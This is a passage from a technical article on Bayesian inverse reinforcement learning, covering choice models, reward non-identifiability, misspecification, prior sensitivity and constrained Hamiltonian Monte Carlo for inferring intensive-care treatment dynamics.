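Without the normaliser, the formula gives higher rewards more posterior density whether or not they explain the expert's choices. Adding 1 to the reward of every state raises every Q-value by 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.95. With α = 1, this multiplies the posterior density by e²⁰ for each recorded choice, even though the expert would behave the same way. If the prior is uniform between −Rmax and Rmax, a reward of Rmax in every state is a most probable answer whatever the expert did, because raising a reward can never lower a Q-value.

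The running example has the same problem. If p2 is 0.5 and w is unknown, a choice of a2 has weight exp(4.75αw/10), which increases with w, so seeing the expert take even the worse route to the goal would raise the estimate of the goal's value. If p2 is unknown, 20 choices of a1 give no information about it, because Q(a1) is 7.6 for every p2.

The softmax model avoids this by dividing by the sum over the actions available in the state. An added constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the exponential term in the 2007 paper "ad hoc" and probably the paper's weakest point. They use the normalised form, which has since become standard. Adding a constant to all rewards is a quick test of any implementation for tasks that never end, because the log-likelihood shouldn't change.

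### Separating what experts want from how well they pursue it

All these models assume that the expert is trying to do well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Even an analyst who knows the policy perfectly has to infer both R and p from it.

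Behaviour alone cannot determine which reward function and planner produced it. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy. Observing the person in more environments can resolve other kinds of ambiguity, but it does not necessarily resolve this one.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they argue that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

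- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and greedily collects it.
- The person gets a penalty of 1 for each of those actions and greedily seeks penalties.

Running any explanation that reproduces the policy produces the policy itself, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into one of these three. So in any reasonable programming language, none of the three can be much longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so the explanation that a person competently pursues R is about as simple as the explanation that they competently work against the opposite of R.

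The conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong answer also requires the sensible explanation to be clearly longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They note that a sensible explanation must specify the size of every bias, that cultures differ about what counts as rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for finding one. This is good evidence that the sensible explanation is complex. But human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that produces it might compute it from people's actual aims and habits of thought.

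A similar argument would seem to count against physics. An empty initial state and a law that lists every event in order would explain everything that has ever happened, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. The comparison has limits, because any compact explanation is enough to predict a person's behaviour, but helping that person requires the right reward.

Neither objection rules out the reversed explanation. In the softmax model, β = −1 with a goal worth −10 gives exactly the same probabilities as β = 1 with a goal worth 10. Bayesian methods avoid this ambiguity by requiring β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions, and suggest that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want. A positive β is easy to accept in most expert settings. For example, few analysts need to consider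 that an intensive-care team wants to lower its patients' blood pressure further. Assumptions about the size and form of the expert's mistakes are much less secure.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that an analyst must either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) learn the model from earlier tasks whose rewards are known, for example because clinicians wrote their treatment goals in the notes. They judge a candidate reward by how experts with similar rewards acted in similar states. This replaces the softmax formula with the assumption that the new expert behaves like the earlier ones.

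### How much harm a wrong choice model does

No choice model is exactly right, so the size of the resulting error matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the expert's policy may differ from the assumed one by any amount, however small, no continuous choice model, including the softmax model, can guarantee a distance below 1.

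When an expert is nearly indifferent between actions, a tiny distortion in behaviour is enough to reverse the inferred preference. If p2 is 0.5 and β is 1, for example, the expert picks a1 50.07 per cent of the time when the goal is worth 0.01 and 49.93 per cent when it is worth −0.01.

Skalse and Abate also prove that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong at all, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, roughly the distance between unrelated rewards. In the two-state example, potential shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1,000 has no effect on an expert whose discount factor is 0.9. For an expert with a discount factor of 0.89, the same change amounts to a bonus of 10 for every step that ends in B. An analyst who assumes 0.9 would treat the original and shaped rewards as interchangeable, even though this expert would behave very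 differently under each.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and the results can be much milder when the reward has only a few parameters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result of each kind. When actions are continuous, an expert who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model can still cause a very large error, but only through deviations at exactly the recorded actions. If the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, the expected squared error is at most

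(2/c) × D

where c measures the strength of the concavity and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the expert's policy and the assumed one. Halving D halves this limit. The limit may be too loose to be useful, however. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, their formula allows D to be as high as 16 when the expert's beliefs about the dynamics are off by only 0.01.

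Hong and colleagues found moderate errors in experiments. When they simulated experts who underestimated randomness or were short-sighted, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with D. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to the players' actual behaviour. Each test had only one unknown number, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate object that the theory assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice, and that the distance between parameters can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Both sets of results support keeping the reward simple and removing flat directions before relying on an approximate choice model.

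Knowing what type of mistake the expert makes can matter more than knowing how irrational the expert is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared inference that used the correct model of a simulated person's bias with inference that always assumed a softmax expert. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than differences between the biases did. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without considering a larger reward further away. An analyst who assumes a softmax expert concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

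Some biases prevent the analyst from finding the right policy even with a correct model. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who divide a reward t steps away by 1 + t. For example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the benefit afterwards is 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of people who discount this way does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

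### Why more data can make the posterior confidently wrong

Collecting more demonstrations doesn't correct a wrong choice model. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) applies a classical result to a learner who trusts an expert too readily. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on the models whose predicted choices are closest to the expert's actual choices, whether or not those models are true. In some problems the true model is among them and the learner only takes longer to find it, but in others the learner becomes certain of a false model. *Priors Matter* (2025) likewise notes that Bayesian methods for learning Q-values can give wrong credible intervals even with unlimited data if the likelihood is wrong.

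Suppose p2 is really 0.6 and the expert always picks the better action, a1. The analyst assumes a softmax expert with β = 1, who would pick a1 only 87 per cent of the time if p2 were 0.6. Since the real expert never picks a2, the likelihood is highest at p2 = 0, where the softmax expert would pick a1 99.95 per cent of the time. With a uniform prior, 95 per cent of the posterior lies below about 0.5 after 20 choices and below 0.17 after 1,000. Each repetition of the same correct choice makes the analyst more certain that a2 almost never works. The hard constraint with ε = 1 would keep the upper limit on p2 at 0.69 however many choices the analyst observed.

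The analyst could discover the mistake by repeating the calculation with a different choice model, or by recording what happens when somebody tries a2. Comparing predicted with observed choices would not reveal it, because the wrong posterior predicts the expert's behaviour almost perfectly.

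## Choosing the prior and finding out what it decides

Even with the right choice model, the prior determines how probability is divided among models that fit the expert's choices equally well. In the running example, assuming the expert is epsilon-optimal with ε = 1 limits p2 to at most 0.69. Every value below that limit fits the log equally well, so the relative posterior probabilities of those values depend only on the prior.

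### What the data can and cannot update

Split the unknowns into two groups. Let φ stand for everything that affects the probability of the data and ψ for the rest, so that p(D | φ, ψ) = p(D | φ). (This φ is unrelated to the potential Φ used in shaping.) Bayes' rule gives

p(φ, ψ | D) ∝ p(D | φ) × p(φ) × p(ψ | φ)

The first two factors on the right are, up to a constant, the posterior of φ. Therefore

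p(φ, ψ | D) = p(φ | D) × p(ψ | φ)

The data change p(φ) but never p(ψ | φ). *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) calls these the revisable and unrevisable parts of the prior. An analyst's beliefs about ψ can still shift as the data inform φ, but only through the dependence between φ and ψ that the analyst built into the prior.

In the two-state example, suppose the reward is x in state A and y in state B, whatever the action. A softmax expert with known β then reveals the difference y − x but nothing about the sum x + y. If x and y have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum and difference are also independent. Learning from the data that y − x is exactly 1 therefore leaves the sum with mean 0 and variance 2. Since y is half the sum plus half the difference, it now has mean 0.5 and variance 2/4 = 0.5. The reward x has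 mean −0.5 and the same variance, and no further demonstrations will reduce either variance.

Both variances have halved, but the size of the reduction depends on the prior. If the analyst's prior gives the two rewards a correlation of 0.9, each is left with a variance of 0.95, compared with 0.05 if the correlation is −0.9. If the analyst was nearly sure that x is 0, with a variance of 0.01, the same data give y a mean of 0.99 and a variance of about 0.01.

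The link can be harder to notice when the unknowns are multiplied together. Suppose the goal in the running example is worth 5, 10 or 30, each with probability one third, and p2 has a uniform prior. The log records a softmax expert's choices but not their outcomes, and with β = 1 the choice frequencies imply that a1's advantage is 2.85. As before, all three goal values fit this advantage, with p2 at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, but their posterior probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The uniform prior on p2 spreads the possible advantages over a range of width 0.95w, where w is the goal's value, so a smaller goal gives more density to any advantage within its range. The posterior mean of p2 falls from 0.5 to 0.34. If the analyst had put the same flat prior on the advantage for every w, the three goal values would have stayed equally probable.

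### A flat prior is flat on only one scale

An analyst who knows nothing about p2 might try to choose a prior that favors no value. The usual family is Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). After s successes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + f), so people often read a and b as counts of imaginary past successes and failures. By that reading, Beta(0.001, 0.001) is the weakest of the three priors below, all of which have a mean of 0.5.

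| Prior on p2 | Prior probability that p2 is between 0.01 and 0.99 | Posterior mean, p2 at most 0.69, no trials of a2 | Posterior mean after 6 successes in 10 trials, without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 98% | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 87% | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Beta(0.001, 0.001) | 0.5% | 0.001 | 0.60 |

Without any trials of a2, the choice of prior moves the posterior mean from about a third to about a thousandth, but with ten trials it hardly matters.

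Beta(0.001, 0.001) puts nearly half its probability just above 0 and nearly half just below 1, so it implies that a2 either almost always works or almost never does. The expert's preference for a1 removes the half near 1, leaving an analyst practically certain that a2 never works. The posterior probability that p2 is below about 10⁻²² is 95 per cent. This prior is the strongest of the three here because there are no real trials. It looks weak in ordinary problems because a few trials with mixed results would overwhelm it.

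Each of these priors is flat, or nearly flat, on some scale. The uniform prior is flat in p2 itself, and Beta(1/2, 1/2) is flat in the angle whose squared sine is p2. Beta(0.001, 0.001) is nearly flat in the log-odds of p2 from about −1,000 to 1,000, and probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 cover only the part of that range from −4.6 to 4.6. A prior can therefore express "no preference" only on a particular scale, which the analyst has to choose because the data cannot determine it. The same problem affects an average over the feasible set, a point estimate discussed in a later section.

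### Priors on rewards

Ramachandran and Amir recommend different priors for different kinds of task. For an analyst with no opinion, they suggest a uniform prior on each state's reward between −Rmax and Rmax. The posterior can depend heavily on Rmax. In the two-state example with rewards x and y, if the data show that y − x is 1, then y is uniform between 0 and 1 when Rmax is 1, and between −9 and 10 when Rmax is 10. For someone unwilling to name a limit, they offer a flat prior over all real numbers, which is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. In the same example, the posterior is improper too, because it remains flat over every possible sum of the rewards, so y has no mean and no credible interval.

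When most states have negligible rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero. The Laplacian has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so it allows more readily for a few large rewards among many tiny ones. If B's reward exceeds A's by 1, the Gaussian is highest where B's reward is 0.5 and A's is −0.5. The Laplacian is equally high for every split from 1 for B and 0 for A to 0 for B and −1 for A, so it doesn't settle whether an agent that moves from A to B likes B or dislikes A, an ambiguity that Shehab and colleagues also describe.

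Methods without an explicit prior can have an implicit one. Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior when the expert is optimal and the analyst knows the whole policy.

For planning tasks, in which a few goal states should have high rewards and most states low ones, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a density shaped like Beta(1/2, 1/2), which peaks at both ends. But this density is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones. An analyst who expects one state in ten to be a goal could instead use Beta(0.1, 0.9), which also peaks at both ends but has a mean of 0.1. Either version needs a shift if some rewards are negative.

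All these priors treat states as independent, so the demonstrations affect beliefs about an unvisited state only where the expert had a chance to go there. An Ising prior, which physicists developed to describe magnets, connects neighbouring states:

p(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. Ramachandran and Amir tested this prior on adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has a key or a door is locked, and neighbouring states differ in one fact. Neighbours often have similar rewards, since a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. In games with 10 to 1,000 states, the Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly more accurately than uniform or Gaussian priors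 did. The prior's assumption about neighbours matched these games, so the result shows how much correct prior knowledge can help. The Ising prior could be less accurate than the others on a task where rewards change abruptly between neighbours.

As printed, the formula favours different rewards for neighbours when J is positive, so anyone who copies it should check the sign of J. With J = −1, H = 0 and rewards of 1 or −1, an isolated pair of neighbours is 7.4 times as likely to have the same reward as to have different ones. The rewards also need upper and lower limits, because the density otherwise grows without bound when J is negative.

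Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf used independent Beta priors in earlier work and later moved to a Dirichlet prior, which makes the rewards non-negative and has them sum to one, so a high reward in one state leaves less for the others. They chose it partly to separate the reward from β, since the softmax formula otherwise lets a larger β offset smaller rewards. The separation is incomplete in a task that never ends. Rewards of 0 and 1 with β = 1 lead to exactly the same choices as rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 with β = 5, because the larger β offsets the smaller difference between the rewards, and the constant added to keep their total at one doesn't affect the choices.

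Sparsity priors favour explanations with few parts. Shehab and colleagues' method for rewards that change over time works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the expert's policy. They prove that this produces the fewest possible changes. Several rewards may fit a period, however, and the algorithm picks one. Turning the method into a posterior would require a penalty for each change and a further prior over the rewards that fit each period.

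### Priors on dynamics and priors shared across tasks

The standard prior for transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes. The constant δ that the counting formula adds to every count is the parameter of a symmetric Dirichlet prior, and the formula gives the posterior mean.

With many states, familiar values of δ have surprising implications for actions nobody has tried. If there are K possible next states, the prior probability that two attempts at the same action lead to the same next state is

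(1 + δ) / (1 + Kδ)

For 100 states, this is 2 per cent when δ is 1 and 91 per cent when δ is 0.001. The first prior, although uniform, implies that an untried action scatters the system almost at random, while the second implies that it nearly always leads to the same next state. An expert's preference for familiar actions may add little under the first prior, because an action that scatters the system is usually poor anyway. A better prior gives more weight to next states that are physically close to the present one.

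When several experts pursue related aims, their demonstrations can help to choose the prior. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf assume that each task's reward function comes from one unknown distribution, and they put a prior on that distribution. Every demonstration then improves the prior for the other tasks. They tested this on 20 simulated tasks, each with a softmax expert observed for 50 steps. A single-reward model, which assumes that all demonstrations have the same reward function, led to better policies than the expert's own, and the shared prior did better still. As the number of demonstrations grew, the shared prior's advantage increased and the single-reward model slowly became worse. However, the simulation drew its tasks from the kind of distribution that the shared-prior model assumes.

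Sharing cannot provide information that is missing from every task. A thousand softmax experts in the two-state environment would show how y − x varies between people, but not how x + y varies. If they worked in environments with different flat directions, the demonstrations from each environment would provide some of the information missing from the others.

### Whether more data will end the disagreement

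A well-known Bayesian answer to the complaint that priors are subjective is that people who see enough of the same evidence will come to agree. Blackwell and Dubins proved the main theorem of this kind in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains it. Suppose two people observe the same endless stream of data, and neither gives probability zero to any event that the other considers possible. Then their predictions of the whole future stream converge, in the sense that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero.

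This is a theorem about predictions of the data, and p2 is not part of the data when the expert never tries a2. An analyst with a uniform prior and one with a Beta(0.001, 0.001) prior will both predict a1 on every future occasion, while their mean values for p2 stay at 0.35 and 0.001. If someone tried a2, the first analyst would expect success about a third of the time, and the second would be very surprised by a single success. A long series of such trials would bring their estimates together.

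Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Lindley remarked in 1971 that unidentifiability causes "no real difficulty" for Bayesians, and *Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) uses his remark to introduce a survey of the dispute. A passage in Gustafson's *Concluding Thoughts* is more careful. It describes the factorisation above and adds that a strong prior association lets data that do not involve a parameter "provide a lot of information about it", as happened with the goal's value in the example with three possible goals.

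Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that a proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. In the two-state example, the sum of the rewards is one such quantity. San Martín and González likewise show that all learning is about the smallest set of parameters that fully describes how the data arise.

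A well-behaved posterior is therefore no evidence that the data were informative. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014) gives the example of a probability with a Beta(2, 2) prior and data that leave the prior unchanged. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.91 both before and after, and the posterior's shape doesn't show that the data added no information. The post suggests calling such a parameter "identified from the prior but not the likelihood".

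### Credible intervals inside the identified set

Econometricians call the feasible set under unlimited data the identified set. A posterior can make this set look narrower than it is. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, proved that in large samples a highest-density credible set leaves out parts of the estimated identified set. A frequentist confidence set extends slightly beyond that estimated set.

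With a uniform prior on p2 and a firm limit of 0.69, for example, the central 95 per cent interval runs from 0.02 to 0.68. This interval always contains the true value if that value is 0.4, but always misses it if it is 0.69, however many choices the analyst observes. A credible interval guarantees only that it contains the true value 95 per cent of the time on average over true values drawn from the prior. A confidence interval has to contain the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that value is.

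One remedy is to infer the identified set. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) does this for the economists' version of learning from choices. The data identify the probability of each choice, so the method first forms a credible set for those probabilities, then collects every model compatible with any probabilities in that set. In large samples, the collected set of models contains the true identified set at least as often as its stated probability. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) extends the approach to a wide range of choice models without assuming a particular form for the choice probabilities. Florens and Simoni (2021) put the prior and posterior on the set itself.

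### Reporting the range over many priors

Robust Bayesian analysis is a related remedy. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for φ and combine it with every possible p(ψ | φ) that stays within the identified set. Each combination gives a posterior, and the analyst reports the range. The calculation is simpler than it sounds, because the extreme priors put all their weight on one end of the set:

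1. Draw φ from its posterior.
2. Find the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest that are compatible with that φ.
3. Repeat for many draws. The average smallest value and the average largest value are the limits on the posterior mean.
4. For any claim, the share of draws in which the whole set satisfies it is the claim's lowest possible posterior probability. The share in which some part of the set satisfies it is the highest.

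Suppose a log records 1,000 choices, 945 of them a1, but no outcomes. The expert is softmax with β = 1, and the goal is worth between 8 and 12. The log-odds of a1 are about 2.84, with a standard error of 0.14. Given log-odds of φ, p2 lies between 0.8 − φ/7.6 and 0.8 − φ/11.4, so its posterior mean can be anything from 0.43 to 0.55, depending on how the analyst distributes probability over the goal's value. The probability that p2 exceeds 0.4 is at least 92 per cent under any such distribution. Giacomini and Kitagawa also define a robust credible region, the shortest interval that contains the whole identified set with the stated probability. At 95 per cent, it runs from 0.39 to 0.58. More choices would shrink it only as far as the range left open by the goal's value.

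In large samples, the robust region covers the true identified set as often as it should, provided the set has no gaps. If it has gaps, the method fills them in. Suppose a1's advantage is 0.95 and the goal is worth either 10 or −10. Then p2 is either 0.7 or 0.9, but the method reports everything from 0.7 to 0.9. That range includes 0.8, which the expert's choices rule out because it would make the expert indifferent.

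The best evidence that this work is worth doing comes from macroeconomics. Economists estimate the effects of interest-rate changes from data that determine only how economic variables move together, and they often narrow the possible explanations by assuming the direction of certain effects. When Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to a standard model of this kind, every 90 per cent robust region they reported for the response of output included zero. When the only assumptions were about direction, the conventional results depended largely on the part of the prior that the data cannot revise. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that several studies of such models have traced much of the posterior's apparent information to this part of the prior, even though many of the priors had looked uninformative.

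There is also a good case for using a single prior, which still finds the boundary of the set. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* proves that, for models that restrict a parameter through inequalities, the posterior falls to zero exponentially fast outside the set and stays positive inside it. Analysts also often have useful knowledge about values within the set. Clinicians, for example, may have seen related drugs, but an analysis that allows every prior must still account for the one that puts p2 at exactly 0.69. It is also reasonable to prefer one hypothesis to another that predicts the same data. The previous section's reversed expert, who competently works against their own aims, fits every log as well as the ordinary expert does, but hardly anyone would give the two equal weight.

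A single prior also leads directly to a decision, but a range of priors may not. In the running example, the probability that p2 exceeds 0.5 can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, which doesn't settle whether to choose a2 or the action that reaches the goal half the time. One alternative, used in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), is to rank policies by the most they could lose against the best alternative, averaged over posterior draws of φ. Choosing a2 could lose up to 4.75, if p2 is 0. The other action could lose at most about 1.85, if p2 is 0.69, so the rule selects it. But the rule assumes the least favourable p2 for each action separately, which no single belief about p2 would justify.

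Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that both extremes can misrepresent what researchers know, and propose starting from one prior and allowing a limited set of departures from it. If the analyst accepts Beta(a, 3 − a) for any a from 1 to 2, the prior mean of p2 ranges from 0.33 to 0.67. With the limit of 0.69, the posterior mean ranges from 0.29 to 0.46, and the action that works half the time is better throughout. Their approach seems the most useful for many demonstration problems, as long as the analyst can defend the limits of the set. When nobody can, reporting the full range is more honest. Giacomini and Kitagawa take no position on whether to use one prior or many, and recommend reporting both.

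### A procedure for a prior-sensitivity report

*Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reviews the ways of constructing a set of priors. The following procedure works for most models learned from demonstrations.

1. Separate φ from ψ, using the flat directions found before fitting. Write down the prior's link between the two groups, including any link that comes from multiplying unknowns together.

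2. Simulate from the prior before using the data, and look at quantities an expert can judge. For example, the probability that a2 is better than a1 is 20 per cent under the uniform prior, 30 per cent under Beta(1/2, 1/2) and almost 50 per cent under Beta(0.001, 0.001). A clinician can say which is closest to their opinion of an unfamiliar drug.

3. Compare the prior and posterior of each quantity that matters to the decision. If they are identical, the data contributed nothing. If they differ, raise the likelihood to the tenth power, which imitates ten times as much data. The interval for an identified quantity should shrink by a factor of about three. An interval that stops shrinking, like the one for y in the two-state example, has reached the part that only the prior controls.

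4. Refit with priors that are flat on other scales, and with the prior of an informed person who disagrees. Keep the choice model fixed during this step so that its effects don't mix with the prior's.

5. Compute the range over all priors and compare it with the ordinary interval. Giacomini and Kitagawa measure the prior's contribution as 1 minus the width of the ordinary credible interval divided by the width of the robust one. Using the shortest 95 per cent intervals for p2, this gives 5 per cent for the uniform prior, 7 per cent for Beta(1/2, 1/2) and practically 100 per cent for Beta(0.001, 0.001). The measure ignores location, so report the posterior means as well.

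6. Find the prior at which the decision changes. With a Beta(a, 1) prior and the limit of 0.69, the posterior mean of p2 is 0.69 × a/(a + 1). It passes 0.5 when a is about 2.6, which corresponds to a prior mean of 0.72. Someone who believed before seeing the log that a2 works more than 72 per cent of the time, and whose prior has this shape, should therefore choose a2 over the action that works half the time. Anyone less optimistic should not.

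## Sampling the dynamics that fit clinicians' choices

With a single unknown such as p2, the posterior can be computed in a few lines of arithmetic. A hospital's records involve dozens of patient states and thousands of unknown probabilities, so the analyst needs a sampling algorithm. Benac and colleagues built one for the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care, and it went through three versions. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) assumes that the analyst already knows the expert's policy. *Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) instead works out the near-optimal actions from the log and introduces a more efficient sampler, which the 2026 paper keeps.

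### From counts to constraints

The method starts from the posterior that uses only the recorded transitions. For each state and action, the next-state probabilities have the distribution

T(· | s, a) ~ Dirichlet(N(s, a, ·) + δ)

The mean of this distribution is the counted estimate from the first section. The 2023 version used δ = 1, and the later ones used δ = 0.001. Each state-action pair has its own independent distribution, so at this stage the results of a1 provide no information about a2.

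The expert's choices supply the link. An action is near-optimal under dynamics T if its Q-value is within ε of the best one in that state. To write this in terms of T, take a policy π and let T_π and R_π be the transition probabilities and rewards under it. The values of all states under π are then

V_π = (I − γT_π)⁻¹R_π

and the gap between actions a and a′ in state s is

G(a, a′) = R(s, a) − R(s, a′) + γ Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a′)] V_π(s′)

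Every visited state has to satisfy two constraints:

- G(a, a′) ≥ ε whenever the expert takes a and never takes a′.
- |G(a, a′)| ≤ ε whenever the expert takes both.

The sampler evaluates these gaps using the optimal policy for the candidate T. The constrained posterior is the Dirichlet posterior restricted to the dynamics that pass, then rescaled.

If a1's success rate, p1, is also unknown in the running example, the first constraint becomes 9.5(p1 − p2) ≥ 1. Choosing a1 then raises the estimate of p1 as well as lowering the estimate of p2. With uniform priors and 8 successes in 10 attempts at a1, the mean of p1 rises from 0.75 to 0.77.

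The true dynamics can violate the first constraint even when the expert is ε-optimal. Suppose three actions have true Q-values of 10, 9.5 and 8.9, and ε is 1. An ε-optimal expert uses the first two, which are within ε of the best, and avoids the third. But the third action is only 0.6 worse than the second, so the true dynamics violate the constraint and have a posterior probability of zero. It is worth simulating some plausible dynamics before using this method, to count how often this happens.

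### Why the feasible region is not convex

A region is convex if the average of any two points in it is also in it. Optimisation and sampling are much easier in convex regions, but V_π depends on the inverse of a matrix of unknown probabilities, so the constraints multiply unknowns together.

Suppose a2 in the running example leads to a halfway point with probability p, and the halfway point leads to the goal with probability q. The goal is now two steps away, so Q(a2) is 0.95² × 10 × pq, or 9.025pq, and the constraint requires pq to be at most 0.731. The (p, q) pairs (1, 0.73) and (0.73, 1) both satisfy it, but their average, (0.865, 0.865), violates it because its product is 0.748.

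Benac and colleagues avoid this difficulty for their point estimate by computing V_π once, from the counted model, and holding it fixed. The gaps are then linear in T, and the best-fitting dynamics solve a quadratic programme, a standard problem with fast and reliable solvers. The programme minimises

Σ N(s, a, s′) × [T(s′ | s, a) − T_count(s′ | s, a)]²

subject to the two constraints, where T_count is the counted model. The solution may still violate the real constraints, because its own state values differ from the fixed ones. If so, the algorithm finds the best policy under the new model in states the expert never visited, adds the resulting constraints to the earlier ones and solves again. It stops when every visited state passes.

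Transitions that nobody recorded add nothing to the loss, because each squared error is multiplied by a count. In the running example, every p2 from 0 to 0.69 therefore has a loss of zero, and the solver could return any of them. Adding a small constant to the weights would fix this by selecting the feasible value closest to the counted estimate, which here is 0.5.

### Why rejection sampling fails

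The simplest way to sample the constrained posterior is to draw from the Dirichlet posterior and discard any draw that breaks a constraint. With one unknown and a uniform prior, this keeps 69 per cent of the draws. But draws broke an average of 16 constraints in the Gridworld simulations and 58 with the intensive-care data. If the breaches were independent, fewer than one Gridworld draw in ten million would satisfy every constraint.

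The 2023 version could use rejection sampling because it held V_π fixed there too. Each action's constraint involved only that action's probabilities, so the algorithm could redraw one action at a time until it met its constraint. As printed, the algorithm also requires the Q-value of the expert's only action in a state to equal the state's value exactly, and a continuous random draw will almost never satisfy this. An implementation must either allow a tolerance or keep that action's probabilities at the values used to compute V_π.

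### Bouncing off the constraints

The later versions use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of models like a ball rolling over a landscape. The landscape's height, E, is the negative log of the posterior density, so the ball spends most of its time where the density is high. *Nested Sampling with Constrained Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2010) added walls to this landscape, and Benac and colleagues use their constraints as the walls.

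The coordinates have to change first, because probabilities must be positive and add up to one. Betancourt (2010), in *Cruising The Simplex*, replaces K probabilities with K − 1 independent Beta variables. For three outcomes, the probabilities are 1 − z₁, z₁(1 − z₂) and z₁z₂, so z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0.4 give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Benac and colleagues then take the log-odds of each z, which can be any real number. Let w be the list of all these log-odds. Each new sample takes five steps:

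1. Start from a feasible w, draw a random momentum m from a standard normal distribution, and adjust it by half a step for the slope of E.
2. Move to w + αm, where α is the step size.
3. Convert w to transition probabilities, find the optimal policy under them and check the constraints.
4. If they hold, subtract α times the slope of E from m. If one fails, replace m with m − 2(m · n)n, where n is the direction perpendicular to the wall. This reverses the part of the motion that was heading into the wall. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then finish with one more move and half a step of momentum.
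5. Reject the endpoint if it is infeasible. Otherwise accept it with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)), where H is E plus half the squared length of m. After a rejection, count the old sample again.

In one dimension, a ball at p2 = 0.66 that moves 0.05 to the right lands at 0.71, beyond the limit of 0.69. Its momentum reverses, and the next move takes it back to 0.66. Betancourt warns that stopping the ball at the wall instead would destroy the symmetry between forward and backward motion on which the method depends.

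The quadratic programme gives the sampler the feasible starting point it needs. Benac and colleagues report that the sampler rejects 20 to 60 per cent of endpoints, compared with nearly all draws in plain rejection sampling.

Their pseudocode leaves three details to the reader. It omits the acceptance test in step 5, which corrects for the error from taking finite steps. It computes the direction n from the gradient with respect to T, but the momentum is for w, so the gradient must be converted using the chain rule. E must also include the change of coordinates. On the log-odds scale, a Beta(a, b) variable z has density proportional to z^a × (1 − z)^b, without the usual −1 in each exponent.

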